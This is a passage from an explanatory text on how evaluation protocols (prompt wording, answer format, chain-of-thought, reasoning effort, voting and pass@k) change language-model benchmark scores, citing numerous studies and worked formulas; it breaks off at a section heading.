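Tests that use the same prompt style can still differ in other parts of the protocol. In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on GSM8K as a trial of joint testing. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that all three put eight solved examples with written steps into the prompt, and that the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The British team measured 94.8%, the American team 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

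The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how each team parsed answers and to the token limits for the written steps. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, within 0.2 points of the American result from the same examples. The British score stayed at 94.8%.

The American and British results had error margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points, which match the standard error for 1,319 questions. Singapore's correction was 6.3 points, more than ten times as large. Margins of this kind measure chance variation from the choice of questions, not faults such as a parser discarding correct answers. The teams found the fault only because three of them had run the same test and could compare transcripts. A single institute publishing 89.9% would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

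The same exercise included SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions and did not ask for written steps. The model scored 73.3 for the British team, which gave no examples, and 77.5 for the Singaporean team, which gave four. The American team asked for written steps and spent extra time optimising detailed instructions for the test, and the model scored 82.7. All three results are valid, but the American one is closer to what the model can do after some work on the prompt, and the British one is closer to what a user gets from a plain request.

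### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

The answer format can matter more than the wording. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions, each with and without answer options. Most came from safety benchmarks, which measure things like social bias, the repetition of common falsehoods, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed). MMLU, which is not a safety benchmark, served as a comparison.

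| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the answer options raised the models' safety scores by 5 to 20 points and lowered their scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, by 9 points. Guessing explains part of the MMLU drop, since a model that knows 76.2% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 82%. The safety gains are harder to interpret because a parser graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole evaluation procedure, not to any change in how safe the models are. The samples were also small, with 70 questions on sycophancy and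 30 from TruthfulQA.

In a larger experiment with 60,112 graded responses from six models, Gringras measured the effect of three scaffolds on safety scores. ReAct and a scaffold that uses a second model call as a critic each lowered the average by 0.8 points. Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. The format therefore had a larger effect than ReAct or the critic scaffold, while the effect of map-reduce lies within the format's range. Map-reduce also changes the format, since in a sample of questions it split, only 8 of the 423 prompts for the separate parts included the answer options.

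The question format also affects which model scores best. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in the multiple-choice version, and Claude Opus 4.6 did in the open-ended version. A developer choosing the less sycophantic model for a chat service would do better to use the open-ended result, since chat users don't supply a list of options.

### Averages, best prompts and quantiles

Testers who want to go beyond one prompt have several options, and each answers a different question. In the invented example, they disagree about the winner:

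| What the tester reports | The question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 alone | Which model does better with this prompt? | 70 | 58 |
| Average over the prompts | Which does better with a typical wording? | 60 | 62 |
| Best prompt for each model | Which does better after tuning the prompt? | 70 | 66 |
| Worst prompt for each model | Which does better with an unlucky wording? | 50 | 58 |

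Averaging scores over a distribution of prompts suits a developer describing a new model to a broad public, because nobody controls how the public will word its prompts. Averaging also reduces the interaction between model and wording, since a wording that favours one model is only one of many. The prompts don't need much hand-checking. Between 10 and 16% of the paraphrases that Mizrahi and colleagues generated were faulty, but removing them hardly changed how the models ranked by average, best or combined score.

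An average doesn't show how much scores vary between prompts, so a tester can also report quantiles, such as the scores that 5% and 95% of the prompts fall below. A user can see from these how badly an unlucky wording could score. Quantiles are easier to compare between studies than the gap between the best and worst prompt, because that gap tends to grow as the tester tries more prompts. Sclar and colleagues expected that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

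Running hundreds of prompts on every question takes a lot of compute. PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues that Hua and colleagues cite, estimates the distribution of accuracy across prompts more efficiently. If only the best and worst prompts matter, a search can concentrate on the promising candidates. FormatSpread, a tool from Sclar and colleagues, keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format. In every round it draws one value from each distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. It uses half of its responses to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 responses, its estimate of the gap between the best and worst formats was within 1 point of the true value, while dividing the responses equally among the formats gave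 an error of 4 points.

Choosing the best prompt for each model suits a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product and has the resources to tune it. It also narrows the elicitation gap, so the result is closer to the model's capability. For products that need both a high best score and consistency, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score, which is the best result multiplied by one minus the gap between best and average. In the example, A scores 63.0 and B scores 63.4, and this near tie conceals how differently the two models behave.

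### Tuning on the test questions

The best-prompt score is valid only if the tester chooses the prompt on one set of questions and measures it on another. Every measured score contains some luck, and picking the highest score also picks good luck. If K prompts are equally good and their scores have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the winner will on average look better than it is by

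inflation = σ × E[ max(Z₁, …, Z_K) ]

where each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. For ten prompts the expected maximum is 1.54, so errors of 3 points inflate the best score by 4.6 points. For a hundred prompts it is 2.51, and the inflation is 7.5 points. A developer who tries a hundred prompts on its own model and ten on a competitor's therefore gains about 3 points from the unequal search, even if every prompt is equally good.

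Tuning can also find a wording that really helps with the questions used for tuning but with few others. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes both kinds of inflation, which is why Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to do it.

The same arithmetic applies to trying many versions of a model. Messing cites a report by Singh and colleagues that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two responses, and that only the top result appeared. In Messing's simulation, which used language models as judges, choosing the best of 27 added 56 rating points with one judge and one prompt, and 32 when averaging over three judges and five prompts. Averaging reduces σ, so luck adds less to the top score.

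If a published prompt never changes, developers can tune a model to it during training. Mizrahi and colleagues checked OpenAI's models on the simple language tasks and found that the original instructions beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. This is weak evidence of tuning, because the benchmark's creators may have written clearer instructions than GPT-3.5 did in its paraphrases.

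### What an error bar covers

A confidence interval answers yet another question: how far might the score move if the tester repeated the test with a new sample? The answer depends on what the new sample includes. Leaving out smaller terms, the variance of one model's average score over N questions and V prompts is

Var ≈ σ²(question) / N + σ²(prompt) / V + σ²(rest) / (N × V)

The usual error bar leaves out variation between prompts, and testing more questions with a single prompt doesn't reduce the error from that variation. A model might have 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions and a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts, which is towards the upper end of Song and colleagues' results. The usual standard error would be 1.3 points, but including prompt variation would raise it to 2.4. Using ten times as many questions would lower that only to 2.0, while dividing the original 1,000 questions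 among ten prompts would lower it to 1.4 with no additional model calls.

Larger tests can make the usual confidence interval less trustworthy. In Messing's simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons per model. With 2,000, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

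Very small tests have a different problem. If a model answers all 33 thermodynamics questions correctly, the standard formula gives an implausible standard error of zero. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that intervals based on the normal approximation fail on small benchmarks. It also cites Miller's work on standard errors for groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage.

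Some published intervals include only the variation between identical reruns, which made up no more than 1.2% of the variance in *ReasonBENCH* (2025). On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, such intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacently ranked models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

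## Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

A model often gets a word problem right only when it writes out the calculation before answering. Testers commonly get an ordinary model to write steps by putting solved examples with written steps in the prompt (few-shot chain-of-thought) or by adding a request such as "Let's think step by step" (zero-shot chain-of-thought), which Kojima and colleagues proposed in 2022. The table compares both methods with an answer-only prompt on one problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so how many apples does it have?

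| Protocol | What the tester adds to the question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, few-shot | Solved problems that give just the result, such as "The answer is 11." | "The answer is 27." |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | The same problems with their steps, such as "5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. "The answer is 9." |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step." | Steps in the model's own style, then 9 |

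The two few-shot responses come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The zero-shot response is only an illustration. All three protocols are single-shot.

### Why written steps add computation

Most of today's language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result. A model with 60 layers therefore has 60 rounds of processing to work out the first token of its response, however many consecutive steps the question requires.

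Written steps get around this limit because the model reads every token it has written as new input. After writing "23 − 20 = 3", it can use the 3 to begin the addition in the first layer, so the subtraction and the addition no longer have to fit into one pass through its layers. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

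A large model has enough layers for two small sums, so the limit matters more for long calculations. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction on a list rearranges them. A model that writes down the new order after every instruction needs only the latest order and the next instruction. A model that has to answer immediately could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays the same, so a long enough list requires more rounds than the layers can perform. The model could avoid this only with a shortcut that takes a fixed number of rounds for a list of any length, and complexity theorists generally believe that none exists.

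### The expressivity theorems

Several theorems make this argument precise, using two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority votes, and whose size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. NC¹ limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method for the cups. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Researchers usually assume that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, which is written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

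Feng and colleagues studied arithmetic expressions with brackets, calculated modulo a prime number so that every number is a single token. Their transformers store internal numbers with about log n bits for inputs of length n. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is an input length at which no such transformer can answer every expression without writing intermediate steps. With written steps, for any maximum length, some five-layer transformer can correctly solve every expression up to that length, and its width doesn't depend on the length. The same contrast holds for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough with written steps.

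Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. If t(n) is the number of steps allowed for an input of length n, their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means that if a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) can solve a problem in about t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it with about t(n) written tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved, and attention finds the most recent entry for the machine's current position. The right side means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer with about t(n) + log n units of memory, since it only has to store the tokens written so far and do a small calculation for each one.

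| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need about log n memory |
| About n | Every task for a finite-state machine, such as the cups, and some harder ones |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A very short chain of thought therefore adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help.

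*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for transformers with fixed precision, which is what real hardware has. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. With T steps and a width that grows as log n, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without chain-of-thought place them within TC⁰, while a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

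The theorems address whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper limits apply to trained models too, but that their positive results don't imply that a model can learn to use the steps well. The positive results also require an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how layers normalize their inputs. The negative results concern inputs of growing length, so a large model might still answer every problem on a particular test without intermediate steps.

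Small transformers can learn to use written steps if they get enough training on one task. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, accuracy without steps mostly stayed below 60%, while models that had seen enough worked solutions learned the tasks and handled longer inputs. Li and colleagues found that a few layers were enough to combine permutations (the cup problem) with steps, whereas models without steps needed a great many layers, if they learned the task at all. A general-purpose model gets much less practice on any one such task, so testing is the only way to find out how much written steps help it.

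### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight solved examples and gave them to existing models without further training. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
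| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The largest PaLM model more than tripled its score, while the small models lost accuracy. Gains were also larger on harder problems. PaLM 540B rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, but scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting. Results outside mathematics were mixed, and GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a commonsense test.

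Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting only helps models with around 100 billion parameters or more, although it also tripled PaLM 62B's GSM8K score. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often never reached an answer the parser could read, so formatting explains part of their losses. The size threshold is specific to that generation of models. In tests by Lei and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, wrote out its working and solved about 90% of GSM8K.

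Wei and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt to find out which part of the method mattered, and tested LaMDA 137B on GSM8K and on MAWPS, an easier set of word problems.

| What the examples contained | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Steps in words, then the answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
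| The answer, then the steps | 6.1% | 43.6% |

Putting the reasoning steps after the answer didn't help, so the benefit can't come only from the extra information in the examples. The model has to write the steps before it answers. Writing only an equation helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, where the model often couldn't turn the story into an equation in one step. Dots in place of the steps gave the model extra tokens but no way to record an intermediate result, and accuracy stayed at the answer-only level. Greenblatt found a gain from filler in Claude Opus 4.5, but it was small compared with the gain from written reasoning.

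Scores also depended on who wrote the examples. Three of the researchers independently wrote steps for the same problems, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. When the task was to determine whether a coin was still heads up after several people flipped it or left it alone, the three sets gave 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In another trial, two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. Without the third attempt, they might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

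### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

If written steps mainly add serial computation, they should help with calculations and do little for questions that only require recall. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. They also tested both methods themselves, using 14 models on 20 datasets.

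In the published results, chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues don't count this small rise as a success for chain-of-thought, because writing out steps uses more computation than answering directly, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount.

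Their own tests showed the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no difference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the response contained an equals sign. This marker is crude and partly depends on whether the model writes an equation, but it identifies calculations well.

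Chain-of-thought prompting can improve results on some datasets even when the average gain is small. Sprague and colleagues made 182 comparisons on datasets of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, and 59 showed a statistically significant improvement under a strict correction for multiple tests. MMLU and its harder version accounted for 26 of these. Most of the models also improved on StrategyQA, whose questions are designed to require several steps.

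A further experiment separated planning from calculation. Models first wrote a formal plan for each problem, such as a short program, and then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step. Most of the gain usually came from working through the plan rather than from having it. Passing the plan to a symbolic solver usually worked better still. Both results fit the serial-computation account.

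All 14 models wrote out steps because they were prompted to, so these results may not hold for models trained to reason at length. However, the same pattern appears in at least one newer model. Lei and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B skipped its steps, it did worse in subjects like mathematics and physics, but not in philosophy.

### Problems larger than the examples

Examples that show reasoning steps might teach a model a general procedure, or they might help only with problems that closely resemble the examples. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which the solver rearranges blocks into a required order. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems required stacks of up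 to 20.

GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 block-stacking problems without examples, 8.8% with answer-only examples and 59.3% with examples that explained each step. Accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the procedure (put the next block on top) is the same at any height. A conventional planning program solves all of these problems.

Stechly and colleagues also argue that only the narrowest prompt, written for this exact kind of problem, helps much. Their figures support this less clearly. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with a more general prompt that explained how to take apart and rebuild any arrangement. Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1% with that prompt and 24.5% with the narrow one. The most general prompts did fail. With "think step by step", GPT-4 scored only 5.0%.

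The gain from written steps also disappeared as problems grew longer when GPT-4-Turbo had to join the last letters of a list of words or simplify a nested arithmetic expression. The coin task was an exception, and accuracy stayed above 90% until about 30 flips.

One possible explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, then

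P(all n steps correct) = qⁿ

If each step has an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct is 90% for 5 steps, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50. Stechly and colleagues reject accumulating errors as the explanation for the arithmetic task because the models they checked solved all 118 possible single-digit operations correctly. But each step of a long expression also requires the model to find the right bracket and copy everything else correctly. Those errors would accumulate in the same way, and testing the operations separately wouldn't reveal them.

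The examples may contribute little beyond prompting the model to write out steps. GPT-4-Turbo scored 96.8% on the coin task and 48.2% on the letter task when the examples contained incorrect steps, compared with 98.9% and 51.1% when the steps were correct. With no examples and only an instruction to think step by step, it scored 95.7% and 52.5%.

### What changes with reasoning models

Because reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being asked, a prompt that requests steps helps much less than it used to. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton business school report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a prompt on GPQA Diamond, 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked every question 25 times under each condition. One prompt told the model to answer directly "without any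 explanation or thinking", and the other ended with "Think step by step."

| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 5 to 15 seconds to ordinary models' response times, an increase of 35 to 600%. It added 10 to 20 seconds for reasoning models, an increase of 20 to 80%.

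The small gains for reasoning models measure only the effect of the chain-of-thought instruction, because these models normally reason before responding even when prompted to answer directly. To measure what the reasoning contributes, a tester has to turn it off, as Greenblatt did with Claude Opus 4.5, which then solved only half as many problems. The gains for ordinary models also depend on the baseline. Many of them wrote a short chain of thought when given neither instruction, so part of their measured gain comes from the direct-answer prompt lowering the score it is compared with.

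Asking for written steps can also make a model less consistent. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times and measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly every time. When the prompt requested steps, this share rose by 10.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even occasional mistakes lower this measure sharply. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 78% chance of answering it correctly 25 times in a row, and at 97% the chance is only 47%. Written steps can therefore raise the average by helping with hard questions, while introducing rare errors on easy ones.

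### Reasoning effort and token limits

With many reasoning models, the tester can choose a level of reasoning effort, such as low or high, which influences how much the model writes before it answers. A token limit cuts off the response at a fixed length. Both settings are part of the evaluation protocol, and either can change a score by more than prompt wording usually does.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) varied the effort setting of GPT-5.4 on an ordering task. Each problem describes a line of people in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The main test used lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 problems at each length, and a separate test used lines of 2,048. A reworded version of each problem stated some relations in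 reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled the sentences. The token counts are averages.

| Effort | Up to 1,024 people | Tokens | 2,048 people | Tokens | 2,048 people, reworded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 0 | 67.0% | 0 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 1,014 | 64.5% | 3,623 | 53.0% | 910 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 1,641 | 85.0% | 10,230 | 61.5% | 7,412 |
| High | 99.9% | 2,052 | 94.0% | 15,130 | 65.0% | 16,641 |

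In the main test, moving from no effort to low effort added 20.6 points for about 1,000 tokens. Moving from low to high used another 1,000 tokens but added only 2.2 points, because there was little left to gain. With 2,048 people, moving from low to high added 29.5 points on the original wording and used four times as many tokens. Testing only the shorter lines would therefore make low effort look nearly as good as high, although it is much worse on the longest ones.

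Even at high effort, the model answered only 65.0% of the reworded 2,048-person problems correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. None of these responses hit a token limit. Length may not be the only cause of the errors, since the 2,048-person problems also presented the information differently from the others.

The task also has a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The person at the front appears in only one sentence, so a model can answer the question by finding that sentence, without working out the whole line. The failures could therefore be failures to find or interpret that sentence. The shortcut also makes the gains harder to explain, because a model could in principle use it without writing any steps. Part of the 20.6-point gain may come from searching the text more carefully rather than from longer chains of deduction.

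Jiang and Zhai also ran Qwen3.5-27B with its thinking mode on and a limit of 24,000 tokens. Every answer it finished on the original wording was correct, but it solved only 87.0% of the problems, because the rest ran out of tokens. When unfinished responses count as wrong,

score = share of responses finished × accuracy of finished responses

On the reworded problems, accuracy among finished answers was still 99.6%, but the overall score fell to 79.1% because the model finished only about 79% of them. The rewording mainly affected whether the model finished in time, and a tester who reported only the overall score would probably mistake the drop for worse reasoning.

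### When more thinking lowers accuracy

More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. On the reworded 2,048-person problems, GPT-5.4 scored lower at every reasoning effort level than with no reasoning effort. With 200 problems per condition, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points, so the losses at medium and high effort could be due to chance, but the 14.5-point loss at low effort is about three times the standard error.

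At low effort, the model seems to have stopped reasoning too early and given a default answer. It averaged 910 reasoning tokens on these problems, compared with 1,545 on the much shorter reworded problems of the main test. The agreement statistics that Jiang and Zhai report for the original and reworded versions also imply that it gave the same answer, always yes or always no, to roughly nine in ten of the 2,048-person questions. With no reasoning, it took some account of the text.

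In the Wharton test, asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to think step by step lowered its average score by only 3.3 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 13.1 points. The extra steps seem to have caused errors mainly on questions the model would otherwise have answered reliably.

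## Sampling, voting and tree search

A chain of thought that goes wrong early usually ends in a wrong answer, and a single-shot test gives the model only one attempt. Testers can instead collect many attempts at each question, but they then need a rule for turning them into one result.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the single greedy response with a vote. The tester sends a chain-of-thought prompt, samples m responses at a temperature above zero and extracts the final answer from each. The result is the answer that occurs most often:

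â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

Here aᵢ is the final answer of response i, and the bracket equals 1 if aᵢ equals a and 0 otherwise. On the cafeteria problem, five responses might end in 9, 27, 9, 3 and 9. The vote returns 9, although two of the five responses are wrong.

The written steps don't count in the vote, so two responses that reach 9 by different routes support each other. Wang and colleagues expected correct reasoning to meet at one answer and mistakes to scatter. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM 540B improved on every benchmark they tried, most of all in mathematics:

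| Benchmark | One greedy chain of thought | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step common sense) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |

UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the response's length-adjusted probability under PaLM gave 74.1%, no better than simple counting, because nearly all the responses had about the same probability.

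Voting requires answers that can match, such as numbers or option letters. Two good essays are almost never identical, so a tester would first need a way to decide whether they agree. A system can also vote on each step of a long task, as in the million-step Tower of Hanoi run described later.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Three invented problems show the consequences, with ties broken at random:

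| How the model's answers are distributed | 1 sample | Vote over 3 | Vote over very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 60%, one wrong answer 40% | 60% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| Right answer 40%, one wrong answer 60% | 40% | 35% | Nearly 0% |
| Right answer 40%, ten wrong answers 6% each | 40% | 48% | Nearly 100% |

The model is right 40% of the time on both the second and the third problem, but voting produces a wrong answer on the second and the right answer on the third. The right answer wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority.

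Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, using 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were often small. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 45 points on one it gets right 55% of the time. The largest gains on single questions were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46, respectively.

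For these models, strong agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. On the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Agreement may well be a better guide for stronger models, since both of these are small and Llama's single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

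### Voting with reasoning models

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they make are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks with thinking on and off, eight times per question, so the weights were the same in both conditions. To measure how alike the errors were, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

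C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them are the particular answer a. If the wrong answers are 7, 7, 7 and 12, then C = (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Turning thinking on raised the average C in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one.

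Repeated errors make it harder for the right answer to win the vote. However, thinking also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%, so the vote could fail on fewer questions. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four ordinary ones on MATH-500. Going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the ordinary ones, but the reasoning models had much less room to improve, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the ordinary models' errors.

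None of the seven methods that weighted votes by some measure of confidence reliably beat plain vote counting across 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model.

A model that already scores near the top of a benchmark can gain only a few points. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 for about 15 times the tokens, and concludes that the method has become wasteful. But the extra samples also eliminated four-fifths of the errors, which could be worth the money where mistakes are expensive. The evidence for either view is weak, because the difference is at most eight questions and because a second model chose the answer after reading all the solutions, rather than a program counting votes.

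Harder problems leave more room to improve on majority voting. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions. A vote over 16 samples was correct in 78.4% of cases, while at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7%. A perfect method of choosing among the samples could therefore gain about 9 percentage points. In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 answers was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

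### Pass@k

The 87.7% is a pass@16 score. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts per question and see whether one succeeds, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead make n attempts, where n is larger than k, and count the correct ones, c. They then ask how often a random choice of k attempts from these n would include a correct one. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong attempts, so

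pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average over all questions. If 3 out of 10 attempts at a question are correct, then for k = 5

pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

The success rate of a single attempt, pass@1, is 30%. The same ten attempts can therefore yield a score of 30% or 92%, depending on which k the tester reports.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives the correct pass@k when p is the model's true success rate, but its result is too low on average when p is estimated. With the measured rate here, it gives 0.83. For a model with a true rate of 0.30, the true pass@5 is 0.83. Over many sets of ten attempts, this formula would average 0.76 with measured rates, while the formula of Chen and colleagues would average 0.83. An unbiased formula can still be far off on one question, and with 2 correct attempts instead of 3 the estimate would drop from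 0.92 to 0.78. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per question for values of k up to 100.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against setting n to the number of test cases that one program has to pass, since one program is a single attempt regardless of how many tests it is run on.

Pass@k favors varied samples because only one of the k has to be correct. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. A leads 50% to 30% at pass@1, but B leads 97% to 50% at pass@10. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes this kind of reversal in reinforcement learning, where training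 can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, and recommends reporting scores for several values of k.

### Recognising a correct attempt

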